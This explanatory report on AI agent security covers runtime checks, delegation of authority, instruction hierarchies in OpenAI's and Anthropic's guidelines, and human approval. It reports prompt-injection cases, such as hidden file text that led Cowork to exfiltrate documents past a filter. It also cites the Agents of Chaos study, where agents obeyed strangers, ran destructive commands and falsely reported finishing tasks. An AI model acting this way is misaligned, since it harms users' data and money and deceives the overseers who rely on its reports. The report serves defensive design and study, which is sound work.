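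Neither study measured how many complete tasks an agent could finish under its controls. At its strictest settings, Parallax blocked 36% of legitimate actions, so if a task needed five such actions and the blocks were independent, the agent would get through without interruption only about 11% of the time. CaMeL's developers did test it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks with prompt injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than several simpler defences on that benchmark, at a "comparatively modest utility cost", and predicts that this loss of utility will shrink as models get better at writing plans in code.

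### Harm within the permitted limits

A separated agent can do harm without breaking a rule. The underwriting contract in O'Reilly's sample code limits the insured value and excludes two industries, but it does not limit the premium. The guidance to charge about 2% of the insured value appears only in the text the model reads. Under the contract as printed, a quote for a tenth of the proper premium would pass, and an agent that issued hundreds of these quotes could lose the insurer a lot of money without exceeding its authority.

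In a real case of this general kind, an outside researcher found that hidden instructions in a file could lead Anthropic's Cowork to send a user's documents to a stranger through Anthropic's own service. Cowork needs that service to function, so it was on the network filter's list of approved destinations, and the filter let the data through. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination in effect grants access to every function available there. The company now also checks that such requests carry the session's own token.

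Better rules can fix each of these cases, but someone has to think of them. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can be wrong, incomplete, out of date or discriminatory, and that enforcing it consistently doesn't make it legitimate. Consistent enforcement can even increase the harm. A human underwriter might notice that a rule produces absurd prices in one district and question it, while the runtime would enforce it on every application.

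An agent can also cause harm through its words. Parallax checks tool calls, and Fokou expressly excludes cases where the agent persuades the user to do something harmful, as well as cases where many routine actions are harmless individually but add up to harm. Limits on overall spending or activity can help with accumulated harm, but permission checks on the agent's tools can't stop a person from following bad advice.

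### Rules that need judgement

A computer can compare £15 million with £10 million without understanding insurance. The contract's ban on fireworks businesses is harder to apply. A factory that makes fireworks obviously falls under it, but a supermarket that sells them for two weeks a year might not, and a warehouse that rents space to a fireworks importer could be judged either way. In O'Reilly's design, the model fills in the industry field and the runtime compares that entry with the list. The comparison is deterministic, but the model has already made the important decision by choosing how to classify the business.

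Parallax had the same problem. All three attacks that succeeded under its default settings were ambiguous actions that the judging model classified as harmless. One deleted a temporary file, which might be routine cleanup or might destroy something the user needed. The judging model couldn't distinguish these cases because it received no information about the task. Fokou withheld that information deliberately, since anything that explains an action to the judging model could also cause it to misjudge the action.

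The most basic trade-off in this approach is probably how much information the checker gets about the situation. A checker with none is hard to deceive but will often misjudge unusual actions, while a checker with full information can be deceived in much the same way as the model it checks. Stricter settings don't remove this trade-off. At its strictest, Parallax blocked 18 legitimate actions, 14 of them because a classifier trained on examples of malicious text mistook ordinary emails and file changes for attacks. Training on real agent actions should reduce these errors, as Fokou expects, but some actions will remain ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know why the agent proposed them.

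Designers can send the ambiguous cases to a person. That moves the judgement to someone with authority to make it, provided there are few enough cases for the person to consider each one properly.

### Faults in the checking code

Separation makes the model less dangerous by relying more on other software. Fokou admits that Parallax's whole security model fails if the engine has a serious flaw or an attacker replaces it. Any system with a trusted core has this weakness, which is why the reference monitor concept requires a core small enough to examine thoroughly. Parallax's engine is not especially small, since it contains the tools, the classifier, the memory system, a web server and connections to outside services as well as the checks. Separating the checks from the rest would bring the design closer to a reference monitor.

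Fokou also notes that the engine evaluates the command that runs a script but not the script's contents, so it may approve an action without checking what that action will do.

Anthropic's experience suggests that new checking code deserves particular suspicion. The widely used isolation software beneath its products held up, but a network filter the company had written itself let the documents out. Researchers also reported three flaws in Claude Code that involved processing a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project. The permission question itself worked as intended, and Anthropic fixed the flaws by postponing the processing until after the user agrees. None of these faults required the model to reason badly, so a better model wouldn't have removed them.

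### Speed, reliability and flexibility

The checks take time. In Parallax, fixed rules took less than a thousandth of a second, while the classifier stage typically took 1.9 seconds and the judging model 2.1. Fokou attributes most of the classifier's delay to how the program loads it and expects large improvements. A two-second delay would hardly matter for an insurance quote, but an agent that makes several hundred small edits to a program would spend more than ten minutes waiting.

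Isolation can also make a product less reliable and harder to supervise. Anthropic originally ran the whole Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, and the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. The company moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside, so that Claude can still respond and help with the fault. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security. Corporate customers also complained that the isolation kept out their intrusion-monitoring software. Administrators can export records afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

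The loss of flexibility is harder to measure. The expense agent described earlier proposed looking up the policy only after it discovered that a hotel charge was above the nightly cap. An agent that chooses each step after seeing the last result can do this easily, but a fixed program, or a plan that CaMeL writes in advance, can do it only if someone or something anticipated the problem. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* notes that CaMeL also treats injected content as untrusted when it arrives through another agent, so neither a helpful discovery from that agent nor a malicious one would be able to redirect the plan.

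How much of this is worth accepting depends on what the agent can damage. O'Reilly considers its own architecture excessive for low-risk assistants and recommends it where a wrong action costs much more than the controls. That seems right, but controls that are too strict create a practical danger even where the stakes are high. Fokou warns that people tend to switch off a safety system that keeps blocking legitimate work, as many once did with overly strict antivirus programs. The limits have to be wide enough for the agent to do its job, and someone entitled to grant that much authority has to set them.

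## How a person's authority is passed to an agent and kept within limits

People can delegate only authority they have. An official who may approve refunds of up to 5,000 rupees can't authorize an agent to pay 10,000, even if the payment software would allow it. When that agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second shouldn't be able to do more than the first. Infrastructure can enforce these rules only if the limits are passed on with each task, and current systems often fail to do this.

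### The delegation chain

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and describes a five-link chain of authority. A person makes a request. An operator, usually the deployer, configures the agent and gives it credentials. An orchestrating agent divides the task among subagents, which use tools to carry out the actions. The person may ask for something the operator prohibits, and the operator may offer tools that the person isn't entitled to use. The orchestrating agent should therefore start with only what both of them allow.

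Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, state the rule for each later handoff as:

A(k+1) ⊆ A(k)

Here A(k) is the authority of the agent at position *k* in the chain, and ⊆ means "is contained in". Authority consists of four lists: the data an agent may read, what it may infer about people, the tools it may call, and the actions it may take, with any limits on value. An agent can pass on all or part of each list but can't add to it. The infrastructure enforces this by granting the receiver only what the sender both has and requests for the receiver.

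Their example is a complaints system in an Indian state revenue department, where three agents work under a revenue officer. An intake agent summarises each complaint, a department agent looks up the records and drafts a response, and an action agent updates the case and refunds fees of up to 5,000 rupees. One complaint includes a scanned attachment with hidden text ordering a 5,000-rupee refund. The order ends up in the intake agent's summary, and the department agent, treating it as part of the case, asks the action agent to pay. Leaving out the intake agent, the chain has two handoffs:

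| Right | Officer | Department agent | Requested for action agent | Granted to action agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read land records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update the case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay up to 5,000 rupees | Yes | No | Yes | No |

At the first handoff, the officer keeps the authority to pay. At the second, the department agent requests a payment right for the action agent, but the infrastructure can't grant it because the department agent never had that right. The system also records that the request was too broad and that the instruction came from a retrieved document, which should alert anyone who reviews the case.

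The example slightly understates the problem, because the action agent couldn't pay a legitimate refund through this chain either. If the department agent had held the right to make payments, so that it could handle ordinary refunds, the fraudulent refund would have gone through, because it was for 5,000 rupees, exactly the limit. Narrowing restricts how much authority an attacker can misuse, but it can't block a fraudulent refund without also blocking a legitimate one of the same size. A safer design might have the officer grant the action agent permission for each specific refund.

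Darapaneni and colleagues also estimate how much narrowing might help on longer chains. They assume that 8% of handoffs involve a request that exceeds the sender's authority. Without checks, the chance that the final action is unauthorized after *k* handoffs is 1 − 0.92^*k*, or 22% after three and 49% after eight. If each handoff catches 95% of the excessive requests, the figure for eight handoffs falls to about 3%, and a final check that stops 90% of the remainder reduces it to 0.3%. The calculation treats the handoffs as independent, which they aren't when one attacker's message passes down the whole chain, but it still gives a good reason to keep chains short. Narrowing doesn't help when an agent stays within its authority but misunderstands the goal, which in the same model affects 34% of tasks with eight handoffs.

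### The confused deputy

Without narrowing, the action agent would have been a *confused deputy*, a component with broad rights that is induced to use them by someone who lacks those rights. Computer scientists have used the term since 1988. The attacker had no right to order a refund, but the action agent had a refund tool and received the order from another agent in the same system. A payment service that only checks whether the caller's credential is valid would not detect the problem.

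The system should check each action against the rights the agent received for that task, regardless of what else the agent's account can do or how senior the requester appears to be. An attacker who misleads the agent can then obtain only what the task already allowed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to a support agent that acts for a human representative. The agent's effective authority can't exceed the representative's. To use invented figures, if the agent's account could refund $10,000 but the representative could refund only $200, the agent's limit would be $200.

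Surapani and colleagues work through an attack on a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, so the infrastructure grants the assistant permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and then send an email. The permission check blocks both actions because neither is part of reading a calendar, so it works without detecting that the invitation is an attack.

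This works well because the task is narrow. If the user had asked the assistant to circulate a summary of the meetings, it would have needed permission to send email, and neither the request nor an ordinary access token would normally specify the recipients. Some systems have a model translate the request into precise permissions, but Surapani and colleagues point out that a manipulated prompt could produce broader permissions than the user intended.

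### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for delegating authority to agents, but don't claim the list is complete. In their example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent may spend up to $1,500, and a subagent finds a fare of $847.

| Requirement | In the flight booking | Main gap at present |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The payment service can trace the subagent's request to the user | Tracing a chain across several companies |
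| Explicit delegation | The grant names the trip, the date and the maximum price | A shared format for describing tasks |
| Narrowing | The subagent can't exceed $1,500 or book another destination | Evidence of narrowing that another company can verify |
| Limits on combined use | Little risk, since there is only one payment | A method that considers the task as a whole |
| Expiry and revocation | Cancelling the request ends the permission to pay | Expiry that depends on the task and not only the clock |
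| A check before each action | Software checks the amount, destination and card | A standard that makes every action pass a check |
| Tamper-resistant records | The user can trace the charge back to the request | Matching records between companies |

Attribution requires each agent to have its own identity. If ten agents share an access key, the logs can't show which one acted or for whom. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

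Even a separate key for each agent doesn't prove that the same model is still using it, because someone can replace the model behind the key. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour, its cryptographic keys, and a time-limited delegation from a person. They prove, under stated assumptions, that such a scheme can detect tampering and resist impersonation. The behavioural part is probably the hardest to apply, because a language model's behaviour varies even when nothing has changed the model, and a harmless update might change it as much as an attack would.

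### Expiry and revocation

An agent's authority can end before its credentials do. If the Tokyo traveller cancels after ten minutes and the subagent's token lasts an hour, the payment service will still accept the token. A token may also expire in the middle of a long task, and the agent may get a new one without any check that the original purpose still applies. Surapani and colleagues therefore want authority to depend on the state of the task as well as on the time, because an action that is proper as the first step may no longer be proper as the fiftieth.

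*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a company authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, and the agent negotiates with another company's agent for several days. During the negotiation, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in its permission system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The buyer's practical recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process. The paper suggests that the agent should ask for confirmation before committing, and that the marketplace could allow a cooling-off period.

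Short-lived tokens reduce the problem. In the refund system, each token lasts 900 seconds. If the payment service checks only the expiry time, a revoked token could still work for up to 15 minutes. That is better than several days, but long enough for a fast agent to make many payments. A three-day negotiation would take at least 288 of these tokens, and the infrastructure can check at each renewal whether the authority still exists. For a large payment, it makes sense to check again at the moment of payment.

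Revoking one agent's permission isn't enough if it has already passed some of it to subagents. The infrastructure also has to find those subagents, stop their pending actions and deal with any data they have copied. Surapani and colleagues consider this unresolved, especially between companies, where nobody controls all the tokens. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes automatic "circuit breakers" that would cancel tokens along the whole chain if an agent's reputation suddenly dropped or its behaviour looked suspicious. This could stop an attack quickly, but a competitor could also trigger it by making false complaints to ruin an agent's reputation. The paper lists such complaints among the threats it expects.

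Changes to the agent can also make an old grant unsuitable. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain a payment tool without any change to its own code. Surapani and colleagues recommend a fresh approval when an agent's tools change, and count a new model or prompt among the reasons to revoke a grant. They also distinguish suspending or retiring an agent from deleting it, because investigators may still need its records.

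### Many small permitted acts

The rule A(k+1) ⊆ A(k) limits each agent's authority but not the agents' combined authority. Suppose an agent that may spend $1,000 creates ten subagents and lets each spend $1,000. Every handoff obeys the rule, yet together the subagents could spend $10,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, prevents this by deducting each subagent's spending from its parent's budget too. It also sends every subagent's request for an exception to the human at the top of the chain, so a parent agent can't approve one.

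A running total can fail to keep an agent within its spending limit when payments arrive at the same moment. *Provable Authority* (2026), which sets out a protocol from the company ChainIT, describes an agent that may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. With $5,000 left for the month, two proposals for $4,000 each arrive together. If the software checked each one separately against the remaining balance, both would pass. The protocol instead reserves money before paying, in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Once $4,000 is reserved for the first payment, only $1,000 is left, so the second can't go ahead.

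An agent might also split a large refund into several small ones to stay under a limit. The five-plane architecture requires approval for every action that pays out money, so splitting gains nothing, but the paper acknowledges that too many approval requests would make customer support worse. A cumulative limit for each customer would probably cause fewer interruptions. It would have to cover all the agents together because, as Darapaneni and colleagues note, two purchasing agents could learn to divide a budget so neither reaches its limit.

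Surapani and colleagues' requirement on combined use is about information, which is much harder to add up than money. A personal assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may be able to infer a relationship that no single source reveals. The user has permitted the assistant to read each source, but may never have meant to allow that inference. In the work they reviewed, no mechanism limits the combined use of information according to what the original task needs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget that includes limits on data sensitivity, combining different domains, irreversible effects and the number of handoffs. This could reduce the risk, although counting domains is only a rough substitute for knowing what an agent has inferred.

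### Delegation envelopes

Some conditions on an action don't fit easily into a list of rights, such as whether the agent relied on an up-to-date policy. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions an agent may take without asking. In simplified notation:

*D* = {*a* : *S*(*a*) ∧ *E*(*a*) ∧ *P*(*a*) ∧ *I*(*a*)}

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action *a* belongs to the envelope *D* only if it meets all four conditions. The action must do what the request meant (the semantic condition *S*), rest on acceptable information (the evidentiary condition *E*), and follow a permitted method (the procedural condition *P*), and the agent must have the authority to do it (the institutional condition *I*).

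One example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. The new flight has to arrive before the meeting, and the seat availability data must be less than 15 minutes old. The agent has to follow a set procedure, which includes releasing any held seat if the booking fails. It may act alone only if the flight is domestic, is in the same cabin and costs at most $200 more. Within these conditions, the agent can hold a seat and draft a notice to the employee. If the price is close to the limit, it asks first, and it can't change an international trip without approval.

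Steps that are each permitted can add up to a forbidden sequence. An organisation may allow someone to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which covers the order of steps, the accumulated risk and the separation of duties.

Software often can't be sure that the four conditions hold, so a second version of the envelope uses probabilities. An action is allowed if

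Pr(*S* ∧ *E* ∧ *P* ∧ *I*) ≥ *α*(*R*)

where *R* is the severity of the action and *α* is a threshold that may rise with severity but never falls. To take invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 90% for a $20 refund and 99% for a $5,000 refund, and the system is 95% confident in each case. The small refund goes through and the large one goes to a person.

The 95% has to apply to all four conditions together. If the system were 95% confident of each one and they were independent, its combined confidence would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and even the small refund would fail. The confidence also has to be accurate, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Even with accurate figures, about 50 of every 1,000 small refunds made at 95% confidence would break at least one condition, at a cost of $1,000. The envelope therefore also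 needs a limit on the total, which ordinary software can check without estimating a probability.

When a case goes to a person for approval, the approval should cover only that case. In an example from *Provable Authority*, the agent prepares a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. The payment needs approval from Jane, the manager who delegated authority to the agent, and from a second person. Their approval lets this payment through but does not change the agent's own limits of $5,000 and $25,000. A companion paper, *Provable Compliance* (2026), adds that when two people must approve, both must approve exactly the same transaction.

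### Passing on responsibility

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, also requires each subagent to receive only the permissions its part of the task needs. But under its proposal, if agent A delegates a task to B and B passes part of it to C, B remains responsible to A for the whole task. B has to check C's work and give A signed evidence that it did so. If C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B liable under their agreement, and B then seeks recourse from C.

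In a long chain of delegation, the person at the start can't be expected to inspect every subagent. The paper suggests *liability firebreaks*, points set in advance by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. These would be stricter for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database.

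Firebreaks make most sense where different companies run the agents. An agent has no money of its own to compensate anyone, so B's acceptance of liability is worth something only if a company backs it or someone has deposited money beforehand. The paper proposes such deposits. If one company runs all three agents, moving liability from one to another gives an injured customer nothing extra.

### What people have built and tested

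Some of these mechanisms are already in everyday use. OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to an account on another, provides tokens that expire, and large cloud platforms check an agent's permissions on each call. Narrowing permissions when one agent calls another is much less common. According to Surapani and colleagues, an agent on Amazon's Bedrock Agents calls another using permissions attached to its role, not a reduced set of those the user delegated. Darapaneni and colleagues compared five widely used agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, and found that none enforces narrowing at a handoff, so the deployer has to add it.

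*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test that shows the value of enforcing limits in software. An operator asked an agent for an immediate $1,200 refund, which was above the $500 limit, and the correct response was to pay nothing and refer the request to someone else. In one set-up, where the refund tool had no built-in limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. Two multi-agent set-ups behaved correctly in 95% and 90% of trials, but their software would not have blocked the full $1,200 if a model had tried to pay it. When the software did enforce the limit, no refund above $500 went through, but in nine trials the models paid an unrequested partial refund of $500 when they should have paid nothing.

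The other evidence is weaker. *ActWithin* (2026) evaluates a limit on how much money an agent can lose through wrong payments in a batch, using simulated amounts and local test funds. Darapaneni and colleagues wrote code for the refund handoffs and simulated 20,000 tasks for each length of chain. The results matched their formula, but the simulation and the formula assume the same rates, so the match confirms the arithmetic without showing a benefit in practice.

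The delegation envelope and the liability firebreak are still proposals. Armesto and Kolb describe their paper as a conceptual framework and suggest benchmarks that could test it. Surapani and colleagues found no documented implementation for delegation between agents in different companies, where firebreaks would matter most.

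## Whose instructions the reasoning component follows

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but within those limits the model has to decide whose instructions to follow. A travel agency's booking agent may get one instruction from the agency, another from the customer and a third from a web page, and all three reach the model as text. Companies that make models therefore train them to rank sources of instruction. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing the ranking they want.

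A ranking of sources is useful only if the model can tell them apart. The harness normally labels each piece of text as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. The model learns how much weight to give each label, but it depends on the infrastructure to apply the labels correctly.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions and its own policies in a "chain of command". According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction and policy has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, but the blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially the same.

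| Level | Source | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself | Nothing; only OpenAI can change it |
| System | Further rules that OpenAI supplies | Root rules |
| Developer | The business that builds an application on the model | OpenAI's rules, but not the user |
| User | The person giving the tasks, and many of the Spec's default principles | Any level above; the user can also set aside a default by saying so |
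| Guideline | The Spec's weaker defaults | Any level above, even if the preference is only implied |
| No authority | Web pages, files and tool results | Not applicable; the text is information unless a principal tells the model to follow it |

By "developer" OpenAI means what Anthropic calls an *operator*, and "operator" is the clearer word here because that business is often the deployer.

The top two levels hold a fairly small set of prohibitions, and most of the other rules are defaults. A hard rule prohibits the model from helping a user make a bomb. If a user asks to be insulted for fun, the model should generally comply, because the Spec's policy against abuse ranks below the user's request. OpenAI says this structure gives users and operators as much freedom as safety allows. The October revision also moved the principle about controlling side effects from root level to user level,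 so users can now override it. thezvi regrets the change, though it may make little difference in practice.

The rule about web pages and files was already in the first version of the Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thezvi's review of that version, quotes it as treating such text as information, not as instructions. A principal can still give the text some authority. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation guide on a particular page, the steps in the guide become part of the user's request.

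### Anthropic's order of principals

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) names Anthropic, operators and users as the three kinds of principal, whom Claude should generally trust in that order. Anthropic compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer and a user to a fairly trusted member of the public. An operator can change Claude's defaults, restrict what users may ask for, or give users more latitude, but never more than the operator has. Anthropic also issues narrower guidelines, for example on tool integrations. It wants Claude to put these ahead of general helpfulness, but says they should never conflict with the constitution.

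The order isn't strict. An operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some of Claude's trust, and users keep certain protections whatever the operator says. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and it shouldn't deceive them in ways that damage their interests. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals. If an email contains an instruction, Claude should take that into account but has no duty to carry it out.

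The two documents differ mainly in how much they leave to judgement. thezvi describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an account of good character. Anthropic hopes that Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out any rules for itself, though the constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions. The Spec's fixed levels make it easier to predict which instruction will prevail, but the constitution's looser order probably works better when an operator abuses its position.

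### A booking agent with three sets of instructions

Suppose the travel agency tells its agent to book only with partner airlines. A customer asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on any airline, for no more than $300. While comparing fares, the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions for AI assistants to book a $900 ticket and send the customer's passport number to an outside address.

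Under the Spec, the hidden text has no authority, but the agent can still use the fares on the page. The agency outranks the customer, so the agent searches only partner airlines. The customer's $300 limit still applies because it doesn't conflict with anything the agency said. If the cheapest partner fare is $340, the agent should report that and ask what to do.

The constitution leads to the same result. The web page isn't a principal, and an agency has an obvious business reason to prefer its partners, so Claude should follow the restriction and tell the customer that it can't book other airlines.

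The two documents could lead to different results if the agency also told the agent to claim that no cheaper flights exist. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse, since an operator may limit how Claude helps users but may not turn it against them. Under the Spec, whether the agent should refuse depends on the level of the rule the lie would break. An operator can override a user-level default but not a root-level prohibition.

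### What training can do that permissions can't

OpenAI's examples show why a company would train a model to interpret instructions as well as limit it with software. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user has authorized the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The model should still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. A permission check on the amount alone would let the payment through. A programmer could add a check on bank details, but the next suspicious invoice might be odd in a way nobody had listed.

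In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service says that it waives the fee only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Ordinary permissions wouldn't prevent the lie, because the agent is allowed to send messages to customer service.

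In a third example, the model books a business trip to London and must not exceed a $4,000 budget, even if spending more would benefit the user. This limit needs no interpretation, so it makes sense to enforce it in software, where it holds regardless of what the model concludes. The model can handle the instructions that do need interpretation.

### How often models keep to the ranking

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the October Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, had compared earlier models with their own developers' published specifications and also found significant gaps. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released OpenAI's own tests for the Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Both projects cover whole documents, including matters such as honesty and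 tone, so an overall score from either doesn't show how often a model obeys the wrong party.

The Spec's examples may be part of the difficulty. thezvi complains that several considerations already settle the answer in many of the new ones, so these don't teach a model what to do in a hard case. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* made the same criticism of the February 2025 version.

The best measurements concern prompt injection. Anthropic took the rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7, no longer its newest model, from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. They were about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% over 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, 100 of them would succeed about 9.5% of the time:

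1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

The comparison is rough, because the figures are rounded and some targets are surely harder than others. Still, repetition alone can explain the increase, even if the attackers learned little from their failures.

A rate of 0.1% is very low for one conversation, but attackers can send the same message to many agents. If 10,000 agents with this failure rate each read it once, about ten would obey it. The damage would depend on what those ten had permission to do.

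It is hard to say whether other companies' models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standard way to compare agents' resistance to it. Companies tested their own systems with their own methods, and nobody independently verified the results.

### Agents of Chaos

Benchmarks usually make it clear who the principal is, but an agent with an email address and a place in a group chat receives messages from many people, only some of whom have authority over it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six such agents over two weeks in February 2026. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord.

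Each agent had an *owner*, who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. Everyone else was a *non-owner*. In the study, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and were encouraged to try to make them fail.

They often succeeded. Across the eleven cases the paper describes, agents obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands, and accepted an impostor as an owner. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

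Five further cases describe failed attacks, in which agents refused to help forge emails, declined to tamper with data, or recognised an attempt to manipulate them. The agents' failures in other cases therefore don't show that the models would obey just anyone.

Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. Software can check which account sent a message, but a model that sees only the sender's name cannot. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, which were stored in files that the harness gave to the model on every turn. If a stranger persuaded an agent to add text to those files, it could later appear to the model as an instruction from the owner. Anthropic expects this danger to grow as agents keep more memory between sessions.

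The study can't show how common these failures are, because its participants were looking for weaknesses and a single success was enough to count as a case. The agents had unrestricted access to the command line and no limits on their tools, which a careful company would avoid. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people initiated most of the agents' actions, so the study reveals less about agents that work unattended. Enforced permissions would probably have prevented some of the failures, such as running a destructive command for a stranger, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

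### A request from the right person

A better ranking wouldn't have prevented the credential theft in Anthropic's internal exercise, described earlier. The employee who unknowingly passed on the attacker's request was entitled to give instructions, and the ranking depends on who gives an instruction, not on where that person got it.

Anthropic says that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Teaching the model to distrust its users would make it worse at ordinary tasks, because people often paste in instructions from colleagues.

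After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The company added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

Agents can similarly obscure where a request came from. If a subagent reads a malicious document and passes on a summary, the main agent may trust the summary more than it would have trusted the document, because the summary came from within the same system. Anthropic identifies this as a risk of giving different parts of a multi-agent system different levels of trust.

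### When principals disagree

Both documents explain what to do when an operator and a user disagree, but they give less guidance on disagreements between people of equal standing.

Under the Spec's general rule, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should check whether the user wants to make an exception, and order the cake if they do. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, but the rule is a reasonable way to handle one person who changes their mind.

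Following the latest instruction works badly when two people share an agent. Suppose a marketing manager tells the agent to publish a price list today, and a finance manager tells it to wait. Under this rule, the manager who wrote last decides whether the list is published.

Current assistants aren't well designed for use involving more than one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one person that came to involve others. It notes that the usual chat format has a single "user" role for all human input, and that training typically combines people's preferences into one score. An assistant may therefore treat a bystander's words as the user's own, or show one user's stored information to another. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so it can't measure how often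 shared use goes smoothly.

People outside the conversation can also have interests without having any authority. In an example from the new Spec, a user asks the model to help plan a birthday for a friend, Leo. Because Leo recently stopped drinking, the model should suggest ramen and mini-golf, but it should leave his sobriety out of the invitation. A ranking of instructions can't protect Leo because he hasn't given the model any.

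The constitution partly resolves the two managers' disagreement, because it lets an operator give different users authority over different matters. The company could put finance in charge of prices and marketing in charge of the announcement. The infrastructure could also block publication of a price list until both managers agree. If the company has done neither, the agent has no good basis for choosing between the managers. It should leave the list unpublished, since publication is hard to undo, and ask them to settle the matter.

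## What human approval controls, and when it stops working

An agent's request for approval gives a person control only if they understand the request and can affect what happens. A manager who approves a payment without knowing who will receive it has decided very little, even though the log records their approval. How much an approver can decide depends on when the agent asks and what it shows them.

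### Three forms of approval

With *per-action approval*, the infrastructure holds each action until a person accepts or refuses it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally worked this way. According to Anthropic, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network.

With *plan approval*, the person decides on the whole task at once. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, as Anthropic describes it, Claude lists its proposed steps. The user can edit the list before Claude starts and can still interrupt during the work.

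With *exceptions-only approval*, software settles routine cases and a person sees the rest. The London underwriter described earlier works this way, so she sees the £15 million property but not the £2 million one. Claude Code's *auto mode* uses a classifier, an AI system that judges whether each tool call is dangerous. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) explains that when the classifier blocks a call, Claude either finds a safer way or asks the user. If Claude can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking about each action.

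| Form | What the approver sees | What the approver can change | What the approver can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One command or tool call | Accept or refuse it | Harm that builds up over many actions |
| Whole plan | The intended steps, before work starts | Edit, accept or refuse the plan, and interrupt later | Steps the agent adds when something unexpected happens |
| Exceptions only | Cases the software blocked or couldn't settle | The decision in that case | Harmful actions the software let through |

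The approver also needs to know enough to judge what they see. Anthropic considers per-action approval workable for Claude Code only because most of its users are developers, who can read commands. Cowork is for general office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to recognise that `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes every ".tmp" file in a folder and its subfolders, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary.

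### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the company was reporting a rate of 97%.

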